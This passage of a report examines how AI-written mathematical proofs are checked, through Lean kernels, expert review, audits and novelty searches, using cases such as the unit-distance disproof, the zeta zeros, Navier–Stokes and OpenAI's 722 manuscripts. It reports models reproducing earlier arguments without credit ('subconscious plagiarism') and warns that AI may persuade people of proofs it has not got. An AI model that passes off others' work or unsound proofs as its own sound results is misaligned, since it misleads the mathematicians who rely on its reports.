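- The operating systems, compilers and processors worked as intended. An accidental hardware fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer on many machines.
- The people who reported results ran the programs they named.

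More checkers, machines or volunteers can reduce most of these risks, but they do nothing about the first.

Few other results will attract dozens of volunteers with large computers, as the Riemann Hypothesis did. Lean FRO's plans for September 2026 to February 2027 therefore include making external checks a routine part of using Lean. Lean 4.36.0 already has the command `lake check --paranoid`, which exports a project and runs it through Lean's own kernel and the four others that come with Lean. The website Artificial Wasteland used the command on all 26 of its files, and every kernel accepted them. But the site's own review of the same files found 13 places where its web pages claimed more than the Lean code proved.

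## Review by mathematicians

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about a geometry problem that Paul Erdős raised in 1946. OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a companion paper. The paper is the best record so far of specialists reading a machine's proof, because it describes what they recognised in the proof and presents a rebuilt version that others can follow.

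Experts usually look first for the step that does what earlier methods could not, rather than checking every line from page one. They try that step on a case where they know the answer, and ask how the proof gets past the obstacles that stopped other people. If the proof passes these checks, they look for a simpler proof of the same result.

### The unit-distance counterexample

Erdős studied how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid does better. In the grid of whole-number points, each point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five turns these into unit distances. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so Erdős could exceed any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better,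 meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model proved that this is false for some ε.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete proof in a few pages. The proof replaces the grid with a richer system of numbers, in which each number has several versions. For example, 1 + √2 has a second version, 1 − √2, that obeys the same algebraic rules. In the systems the model used, each number has f versions, and each version is a point in the plane. The proof uses *steps*, numbers whose f versions all lie at distance 1 from zero. It takes all the numbers whose versions lie within a certain distance of a chosen centre, and plots only the first version of each. Whenever two of these numbers differ by a step, their points are exactly 1 apart.

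An expert can go straight to the count. Suppose that there are at least uᶠ steps, and let v measure how thinly the numbers are spread. On average, a plotted point then has at least

(πu / 36v)ᶠ

others at distance 1. The number of points is at most Cᶠ for some constant C. So if u stays above 36v/π, or about 11.5v, while f grows, the average number of neighbours grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of points, which disproves the conjecture. The difficulty is to find number systems with larger and larger f in which u stays that far ahead of v. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of number systems in which v stays bounded, and the new part was to find enough steps in them.

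The method also gives the expected result in a known case. The lemma that supplies the steps reproduces Erdős's construction when the ordinary grid replaces the richer system.

Will Sawin, one of the nine, explained why specialists had probably missed the idea. The natural generalisation is to fix one richer number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and let f grow. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample and thought of letting f grow, but such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

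Sawin also asked whether the idea would carry over to a related problem, finding the smallest number of different distances among n points. Larry Guth and Nets Katz have already proved a nearly exact answer. Sawin found serious obstacles, since each prime contributes a much smaller factor in that problem. He was interested in the limits of the method, but his calculation also gives reassurance about the proof. If the construction had carried over easily, it might have contradicted Guth and Katz's theorem, and readers would have had good reason to look for a mistake.

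The nine then simplified the argument. The model had used many primes, once each, and had to balance the number of primes against another quantity that grows with it. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime, used many times, was enough. In the published example the prime is 101. The model also used the number 3 in building its towers, although 2 gives simpler notation. Alon and colleagues could not tell why, though the model mentioned "nuisances" with 2 in its reasoning. Rebuilding a proof like this is a strong check, because the theorem no longer depends on the steps the readers replaced.

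Their example gives an exponent of 1 + ε, with ε about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is enough for a disproof, which needs only some ε above zero, but n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^(1+ε) reached 2n. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), which followed in the same month, addresses the size of the gain.

The companion paper has nine authors, but it does not amount to nine independent referee reports. Daniel Litt says that two OpenAI researchers asked him to check the proof because he knew about the towers, and that he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment, and instead discusses what the result implies about AI. They also read an edited version of the proof. The model had produced the original in one attempt, and people had then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's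 coding agent.

Still, several of the nine work with this kind of number theory, and anyone who has taken a graduate course in it can check their version. Victor Wang thought checking went smoothly because the whole argument fits on a few pages, and that people might have put less time into the details of a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. She thinks mathematicians are not ready for this.

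Lean versions of the proof came next. *Beyond the Library* (June 2026) describes one of 14,831 lines and mentions an independent one of roughly 33,000 lines by a system called Aleph Prover. Both assume two older theorems about the towers, although some accounts call the Lean proof complete. The team behind the shorter version compared its statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand. That leaves little room for doubt, since number theorists have relied on the two theorems for decades and Lean has checked the rest.

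### What expert readers catch and what Lean catches

The nine mathematicians noticed that one prime is enough, that the method reproduces Erdős's grid, and that the manuscript failed to cite closely related work. Checking the proof in Lean would not have revealed any of this. Lean would have accepted the model's original argument as readily as the simpler one. A reader can also find mistakes in a written proof whose Lean version is correct, because the two may differ.

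Lean is better than experts at checking the parts they skip. A specialist who trusts the main idea will often accept a routine estimate without checking it, so a wrong sign or a missing case can survive several readings. Experts also disagree with each other. For example, Trinh, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) report that a majority of the experts accepted six of Aletheia's First Proof answers, but that the experts were not unanimous about one of the six.

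Careful reading by the right people may be enough to judge a proof of a few pages, but probably not one of several hundred. For a proof that long, expert time is better spent on the main idea and the formal statement.

### The zeta proof

Before reading Claude's proof about the zeros of the zeta function, specialists knew where to look for the new idea. Goldston and Suriajaya (2025), in *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line*, had pointed out that removing the Riemann hypothesis from Montgomery's argument would place two thirds of the zeros on the critical line. Only one step of that argument needed the hypothesis, as Anthropic's *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros on the critical line* also notes, so the new idea had to be at that step. It is the inequality about positive and negative parts described earlier.

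A reader can try this inequality on the simplest possible case, a single pair of zeros off the line with no others nearby. The pair adds 2 to the first of Montgomery's two totals. It does so through a positive part 1 + s and a negative part 1 − s, where s is greater than 1. The second total adds the squares of the parts:

(1 + s)² + (1 − s)² = 2 + 2s² > 4.

A double zero on the line adds 2 to the first total and 4 to the second, so the pair adds more to the second total than a double zero does, as the proof requires. In reality the contributions of many zeros overlap, and the full proof has to show that the inequality still holds when they do. A specialist would spend most of the time checking that step.

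Older results provide another test. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Montgomery and Taylor showed in 1975 that at least 67.25% of the zeros are simple, and later work under the same assumption reached 19/27, or about 70.4%. Claude's argument drops the assumption but uses the same information about primes as Montgomery and Taylor, so one would expect about the same figure. It gives 67.25%, whereas a much higher figure would have been suspicious.

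Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, who read the proof for Anthropic, also wrote a shorter note for experts. Outside the company, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper "on short notice". Both were well qualified, as Conrey had proved the two-fifths bound in 1989 and Goldston had helped to develop the method that Claude extended. Anthropic thanks them in its post but quotes no verdict from either, so the post is weaker evidence than a referee's report would be. On 13 August Anthropic replaced the paper with a version that Claude had revised to make the proof clearer and add historical context. The main evidence that the theorem is correct is the Lean proof, which passed Comparator, while the experts' reading helps to explain why the argument works.

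### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI already had a Lean proof when it announced its Navier–Stokes result, so the first specialists to comment did not need to have read the paper. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". His opinion helps in judging whether the theorem answers the question he set, but it is less useful for judging the written proof, since he gave it on the day of the announcement.

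Someone who does read the proof can concentrate on whether its outside forces add up to a smooth force. The proof builds on the layered construction of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, in which each layer needs a smooth outside force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces may not be smooth. Suppose the force in layer k has size 2⁻ᵏ and varies over distances of about 2⁻ᵏ. The sizes have a finite sum, but the rate at which each force changes from place to place is about 2⁻ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1, so the rates do not. If the sizes shrink like 2^(−k²) instead, the m-th derivatives are about 2^(mk − k²), which has a finite sum over the layers for every m. The forces in the real proof are far more complicated, but the reader still has to confirm that they shrink fast enough for derivatives of every order to have a finite sum, while the flow still blows up.

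The most detailed public criticism since September came from Anders Hansen's group, which found that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code differ. As a result, confidence in the result rests more on the formal theorem than on the paper.

The rival project of Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had shown the same gap between code and prose. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can blow up. But Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and he apologised for one of the three papers they released in September, calling it AI slop.

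### A condition the wrong way round

One of the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 is about games for two players who cannot talk to each other. A referee sends each player a question, and they win if their answers together satisfy a given rule. In the quantum version, they may share entangled particles, which can make their answers more strongly correlated. Suppose their best chance of winning one game is 90%. If they played 100 games separately, their chance of winning all of them would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. When the games are played at once, each player sees all 100 questions before answering, so they can coordinate their answers across games, and the chance may fall more slowly as games are added. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the chance still falls exponentially with the number of games, for every finite two-player game with entanglement.

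An audit posted as a preprint that same month reported that the proof contains a reversed condition, and offered a repair. The condition is apparently the test in a selection step that such proofs often use. These proofs assume that the players win all the games with a fairly large probability p, and then select a small group S of games such that players who have won every game in S are almost certain to win any other game. The rest of the proof turns this into a strategy that wins a single game more often than is possible.

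*The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026), a later paper on a related problem, shows the correct way to choose S:

1. Start with S empty.
2. Suppose the players have won every game in S. If some other game then has a winning probability below 1 − ε, add it to S.
3. Repeat until no such game is left.

When the procedure stops, every remaining game has a winning probability of at least 1 − ε, as required. S also stays small. Each addition multiplies the probability of winning every game in S by less than 1 − ε, and that probability can never fall below p, since winning all the games includes winning those in S. After k additions, therefore, p ≤ (1 − ε)ᵏ, which gives

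k ≤ log(1/p) / (−log(1 − ε)).

With p = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, S contains at most six games, whether the players face a hundred games or a million.

If the test is reversed, a game joins S when its winning probability is *at least* 1 − ε. If the players win all 100 games with probability 0.95 and otherwise lose them all, the correct rule adds nothing, because every game already has a 95% chance. The reversed rule adds one game. Given a win in that game, the players are certain to win the others, so the rule adds all 100. If the players instead win each game independently with probability 1/2, the reversed rule adds nothing and leaves every game at 50%. The reversed rule therefore guarantees neither property the proof needs.

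This mistake is easy to miss because the sentence has the right form and the expected conclusion comes after it. It is also easy to make because switching from winning to losing reverses the inequality, so a winning probability below 1 − ε is a losing probability above ε. But a reader who tries the rule on one small example will find the error in minutes.

If the inequality is reversed only in this test, correcting its direction repairs the argument. OpenAI's model also wrote Lean proofs of the ten results, and if the Lean proof for this theorem states the theorem in full, the theorem holds despite the error. The audit would still be useful to anyone who learns the method from the prose.

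### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a public repository, too many for a group of nine to read as closely as the unit-distance proof. According to The Economist's count, carried by Hindustan Times (2026), they solve 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given its agents. Lean code accompanied 127 of the 372, and OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for ten. It did not say which problems the model had failed to solve. Some later reports put the number of manuscripts at 719, presumably because OpenAI withdrew three.

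OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used the construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repairing proofs and correcting statements to fixing one outdated citation. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, citing Scientific American.

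Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that one error had spread to three manuscripts, and suspected that people would find more. Andrew Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean code, which still made up more than half of the total in late November. By then, about 42% of the main results had a formal version, according to the repository. This figure is not directly comparable with the 34% at release (127 of 372 problems), because a problem can have several main results. Kevin Buzzard found that in about one case in eight the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, so the Lean share also overstates how much is settled.

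The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, formed in September after the dispute over Navier–Stokes. On 29 September it published recommendations for AI companies, including more openness about the models they use. OpenAI says it drew on these when it released summaries of reasoning, estimates of computing costs and rules for corrections and citations. It also promised to pay for workshops and conferences. The group did not referee OpenAI's manuscripts, so its involvement is not evidence that a particular proof is right. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group described the release as containing solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but has not endorsed the findings. One member, Martin Hairer,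 had also signed the open letter in which Fields medallists criticised the AI laboratories' approach to mathematics.

Individual mathematicians have sampled the manuscripts, with mixed results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory, found seven relevant, and saw that Lean had verified only one. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better than before. A senior mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

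The same article reports that ChatGPT dismissed one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". This verdict should not count for much unless ChatGPT identifies a specific false step in the proof. A model that often approves wrong proofs may also reject correct ones, especially when the claim is surprising.

One of the headline claims in OpenAI's October release was that its model had proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. In November, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis passed Lean's checkers. The hypothesis rules out every zero with real part greater than 1/2, so the October statement is true, but the model's proof of it could still be wrong. Other claims in the release, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (on how hard it is to find approximate answers to certain computing problems), need separate checks.

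### What to check first

At release, 245 of the 372 problems had no Lean code. If reviewing each one took an expert 40 hours, reviewing them all would take 9,800 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and no one is an expert in all the fields involved. The list of abstracts alone is about 40 pages long. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut told The Verge that going through the list was overwhelming.

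Readers who want to use a particular result should start with it. If it has Lean code, the quickest useful check is to compare the formal theorem with the claim, which can take minutes, and then run the checkers. If it has no Lean code, or the code proves only a corollary, someone needs to read the prose proof.

Someone who wants to help sort the whole collection should start with the manuscripts that others depend on. If a construction has a 10% chance of being wrong and five manuscripts use it, checking it will expose an average of 0.5 faulty manuscripts, compared with 0.1 for an equally doubtful manuscript that no others use. For example, a single sign error led to all three withdrawals. OpenAI's revisions help by making some of the dependencies clearer.

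The best place to start reading a manuscript is the step meant to overcome the difficulty that stopped earlier attempts. If nobody can find that step after an hour or two, the author should explain the proof better before anyone reads further. This rule will delay some correct results, but a referee would ask the same of a human author, and OpenAI can use its own model to rewrite the text or produce a Lean version. Once readers have found the step, they should look up any theorem it cites and try the step on a small example, as with the two-player games.

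Knowing which problems the model failed to solve would also help reviewers judge its proofs, which is one reason to support Sutherland's request that OpenAI publish the failures. If the model tried 100 problems in one field and produced proofs for 60, most of those proofs could well be right. If it produced proofs for only three out of 100 in another field, those three deserve more suspicion, because a few errors could account for all of them.

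OpenAI could have done much of this sorting itself. Townsend thinks it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Mathematicians would then have started with a smaller and more reliable collection, and OpenAI would have had more time to find the sign error.

### The Clay Institute's conditions

The Clay Mathematics Institute leaves the first judgment of a prize solution to the mathematical community by requiring publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance. Verifying a proof in Lean may help it gain acceptance, but does not replace publication or shorten the wait.

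Someone other than the author can write the version of a proof that convinces everyone. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians worked through it and published detailed accounts, and in 2010 the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its Millennium Prize, which he declined.

OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes paper itself, which is unlikely to count as publication in a qualifying outlet. If a journal published the proof in mid-2027, the institute could consider it in mid-2029 at the earliest. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. The formal theorem seems likely to gain general acceptance, and Fefferman's reaction suggests that mathematicians will also accept a breakdown under a smooth outside force as an answer to the official problem. A journal's referees would still have to deal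 with the differences between the paper and the code.

The Lean and Mathlib communities have expressed full confidence in Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and the meaning of the formal statement is not in dispute. But Alpöge has published only the code and a short note, so journals have no paper to referee. The two years can begin only when he or someone else publishes a proof in a form the institute accepts.

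## Whether the result is new, who gets credit and who understands it

Lean's kernel checks only the submitted file, so it would accept a proof that an agent had translated from a 1970s paper and submitted as its own. Whether the theorem is new depends on what mathematicians have already published, and who deserves credit depends on what the people and models involved had seen beforehand. The kernel also does not check whether anyone has learned something from the proof.

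### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, made a similar announcement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős catalogue, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions, though he still considered this valuable because searching the literature is hard.

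The mistake was easy to expose because the solutions came with references, so Bloom could see that other people had written them. A similar mistake is harder to notice when a model writes out the proof itself. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without naming the source.

Laboratories have since described some checks for novelty. Google DeepMind had experts judge whether Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems were new, and Anthropic's agents searched the literature for earlier versions of their zeta result. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of its ten results did not describe such a search.

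### How to look for an earlier solution

Someone who wants to know whether a result is new could proceed as follows.

1. **Search for the main idea as well as the theorem.** A new theorem can rest on an old argument, and a search for the theorem alone will not find it.
2. **Restate the problem in other terms.** Erdős problem 728 asks when a! b! divides n! k!, where k = a + b − n. Dividing (a + b)! by each product turns this into a question about when one binomial coefficient divides another. A search for "factorials" could miss a paper that uses the second form.
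3. **Look for stronger theorems.** A general result may settle the problem as a special case in a paper that never mentions Erdős.
4. **Follow citations in both directions.** Start from the paper that posed the problem and read what cites it, then take the closest known results and read what they cite.
5. **Ask the authors of those closest results.** They often know of unpublished work, theses and failed attempts.
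6. **Record where and when the search took place.** Others can extend a statement such as "we found no earlier solution in these sources by 1 October", whereas "open for fifty years" gives them nothing to work with.

Language models can do much of the literature search, as GPT-5 showed when it found papers that Bloom had missed. But one search may not be enough for an obscure problem. Suppose that 69% of a model's correct answers repeat known results, as in the Aletheia sample (9 of 13), and that a search finds 80% of the earlier solutions. Of 100 correct answers, the search would identify about 55 as old. The other 45 would look new, but about 14 of them, nearly a third, would also be old. The Aletheia sample is tiny, and the rate of repeats is much lower for famous problems because many specialists watch them.

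### The sphere-packing complaint

One of OpenAI's ten August results improves the upper bound on how tightly equal balls can fill space in very high dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depends on an argument that is presented as original but first appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. Miller accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research, and of doing it deliberately.

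Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge had a different complaint, about the publicity for the proof that non-sofic groups exist. The proof's key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, but OpenAI's press release had said that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

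OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. It also changed the press release, which now says that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem".

Miller had not said that the proof was wrong, so this answer does not address his main point. Readers can check his claim about the missing credit by comparing the two papers. Showing deliberate misconduct would require evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, and the article offers only Miller's view that the omissions look systematic. The model may have learned the 2016 argument in training, found it in a search or worked it out independently.

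The difference hardly matters for citation, because a mathematician who rediscovers an argument is still expected to cite the earlier paper once someone points it out. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who examined the unit-distance proof, found that it too contained ideas very similar to ones in the literature without crediting them. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she says that a human who knew of those results and did not cite them would have committed "professional malpractice". It is difficult to say whether a model "knew" a paper, so it makes sense to hold the people who publish the manuscript responsible for finding its sources.

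There is less agreement about who should be named as the author. According to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement by mathematicians, urges them to disclose their use of AI carefully and to affirm "the humanity of authorship". OpenAI argues that claiming human authorship of an entirely AI-generated proof would be dishonest, and Anthropic's zeta paper names Claude as its author. A paper could address both concerns by stating that a model found the argument and naming the people who take responsibility for the text and its citations.

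### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on singularities in fluid equations for most of a year, in what they describe as a private collaboration. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison dates their breakthrough to 15 August, and a week later they had a proof in Lean that an Euler fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force. Late on 7 September they released this proof and two related results, along with Buckmaster's complaint about OpenAI. Twelve hours later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

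The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested.

| Question | Documented or admitted | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI start? | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, say that rumours prompted the run | Buckmaster says OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method |
| Did OpenAI use the pair's data? | OpenAI cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products improved its models | Whether any of their drafts entered the training data |
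| How much did people contribute? | OpenAI's account describes people choosing problems, moving agents and passing on findings | Bubeck had written "very little human input", which Buckmaster calls untrue |
| Did OpenAI try to exclude Alpöge? | Bubeck says he remarked that it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic | Buckmaster says Bubeck twice wanted him removed from authorship |
| Did Bubeck threaten Buckmaster? | Bubeck apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career over such accusations | Buckmaster understood the remark as a threat |

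The dispute about authorship may partly be a misunderstanding. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says the remark concerned a proposal to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, which he thought an Anthropic employee should not co-author. Buckmaster's complaint could refer to the same proposal. TNW notes that nobody independent has tested either account of the calls. Bubeck confirmed his first message to Alpöge, which offered the pair "all the academic accolades" for the result. OpenAI says its staff believed at that point that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes as well.

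The rumour therefore came before the run, and it was wrong about what the pair had proved. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and on all four versions of Navier–Stokes, as one would expect if it had heard only a vague rumour. That does not rule out a more specific tip later in the week. Bubeck says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed to the mathematics. The rumour itself may still have helped. Willison compares the situation to computer security, where the rumour of a bug can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it.

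#### Forced and unforced Euler

OpenAI's defence relies partly on a difference between the Euler results. Buckmaster and Alpöge's blow-up needs a smooth outside force, whereas the one OpenAI's agents found needs no force. OpenAI's result is stronger in one respect, because a force of zero is also smooth, so an unforced example settles whether blow-up can happen when smooth forces are allowed. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge had the forced result first.

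This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't simply copy the pair's Euler proof. It is much weaker evidence about Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's solution does use an outside force. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck says the Euler proofs used totally different means, but the article reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Altman later wrote that the approaches appeared to be different.

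A similar method doesn't necessarily mean that anything leaked. Both teams relied on a layered construction by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers were presumably in the agents' stored copy of the internet. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with a rough force by 2023. Two of the official versions also allow an outside force, so both teams could have reached the same next step independently.

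#### What could settle the question about data

Buckmaster says the pair put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at their prompts and that the model had no live web access. But a model can learn from user data during training without anyone opening a particular file.

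OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, six days after the pair's Lean check. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned this date. Given the timing, the pair's drafts could have been in the training data, but this does not show that they were. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on data from enterprise customers by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. An auditor would therefore first need to establish which accounts the pair used and with what settings, and could then search the training data for distinctive phrases and formulas from the drafts. The auditor could also check the agents' logs, which should record when the idea of a layered smooth force first appeared and what the agents had read just before.

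In future, researchers could protect themselves better by publishing a hash of the file containing a proof before they discuss the proof with anyone. This is the same kind of fingerprint that Sutherland used for the Riemann Hypothesis proof. The hash reveals nothing about the proof, but when they release the file, everyone can check that they had it on the earlier date. A hash published on 22 August would have proved that the pair had their Euler result by then, but not whether OpenAI had seen it.

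Nobody in the dispute denies that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa deserve credit. Charles Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves."

### What a laboratory should disclose

A reader needs the first prompt, every later message from a person, and a description of the model, its tools and the literature it could read to judge how autonomous a run was. The reader also needs a list of the problems tried, the number of attempts at each and the total cost, including failures, to judge how selective the announcement was. Logs let the reader check this information. The companies have released different parts of it.

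| Run | Problems tried | Human input | Record of the agents' work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, zeta zeros | One, with a description of many failed ideas | Detailed, with some of Sumner's messages quoted | Account written from the logs and an annotated transcript | 31 million output tokens |
| OpenAI, ten results | Number not given | People prepared the manuscripts | The model's narration of its thinking for each result | About $2,000 for the searches that succeeded |
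| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | All open Millennium problems and a few others | Summary of the main decisions | Numbers of agents and messages | 300 billion output tokens, "millions of dollars" |
| OpenAI, October results | About 4,000, with the failures unnamed | Little detail | Reasoning for ten problems | On average, about three hours of reasoning with public models |
| Google DeepMind, AlphaProof Nexus | All 353 Erdős statements in a public collection | People or Gemini supplied the formal statements | Analysis of a sample of failed attempts | A few hundred dollars per success |

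Anthropic's zeta account is the best guide to how a run went, but it can't provide a success rate because it covers one problem that Anthropic chose to write about after the run had succeeded. Google DeepMind's paper is the best guide to how often such a system succeeds. Anthropic has disclosed much less elsewhere. In his announcement of the Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge did not specify which version of Claude he had used.

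The October figure, which Hindustan Times reports as an average per solution, shows why failures matter. If OpenAI's agents had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 solved. The real total is probably higher, since failed searches tend to run longest.

A narration is also less useful than a log. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of the ten August results, the theorem about two-player quantum games. He found the model's narration of its proof "interesting but opaque", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The narration goes straight from the problem to the right construction. A log would show whether the model tried many others first.

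Brown confirmed that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success but did not list them, which makes it hard to compare models. Within a day of the August announcement, Alpöge had used Claude Fable to solve five of the ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access. Some critics concluded that Astra was no great advance, but the list contained only problems that Astra had solved, so Fable could at best have tied. Fable might also have solved some of the problems that Astra failed to solve. Comparing the two models would require testing Fable on OpenAI's full list, including the failures.

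### The medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter. Tao posted it on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) and explained that it had grown out of a week of discussion among the signatories. By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other people had signed it.

The signatories' main objection is to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes them as calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of understanding the mathematics. Famous problems have traditionally given people a reason to develop new methods, which others then studied, simplified and taught. If a company publishes an answer that nobody can follow, that reason may disappear before anyone has developed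 the methods. The signatories also worry that results will arrive faster than people can check them and connect them with earlier work. According to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026), they do not reject AI and accept that it can improve and speed up research.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, says in Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. Yuen, for example, spent years trying to extend a theorem about repeated games to the quantum case, and along the way he learned a lot of mathematics and found out that he could solve hard problems. He expected to need perhaps an afternoon to check the calculations in the model's proof, but wrote that even then he would not know why anyone would have thought of this approach.

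Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that people learn from problems they fail to solve. He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences of those (12, 18, 24), and then the differences again (6, 6). He discovered that taking differences n times turns the n-th powers into a row in which every number is n!, and he later understood polynomials better because of it.

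Gowers declined to sign the letter because it treats understanding as the proper goal of mathematics and solving problems as a means to it. Many mathematicians, including him, come closer to seeing problem-solving as the goal and understanding as the means, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong.

His story also weakens the letter's argument a little. He started with cubes, a case Euler had solved more than 200 years earlier, but he did not know that and learned from it anyway. Solved problems can still train students, but they no longer offer the chance to be first, which is a serious loss for a doctoral student choosing a topic.

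*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they have not digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, yet others build on it. He therefore regards machine proofs that a program has verified as an additional tool for mathematicians. Nguyen works for one of the companies that the letter criticises, but that does not weaken his example. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees with the letter about understanding but thinks its authors missed an opportunity. Universities and journals have rewarded people for the number of results they publish, and he finds it strange to blame machines for being good at producing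 results.

### What people have built on the results

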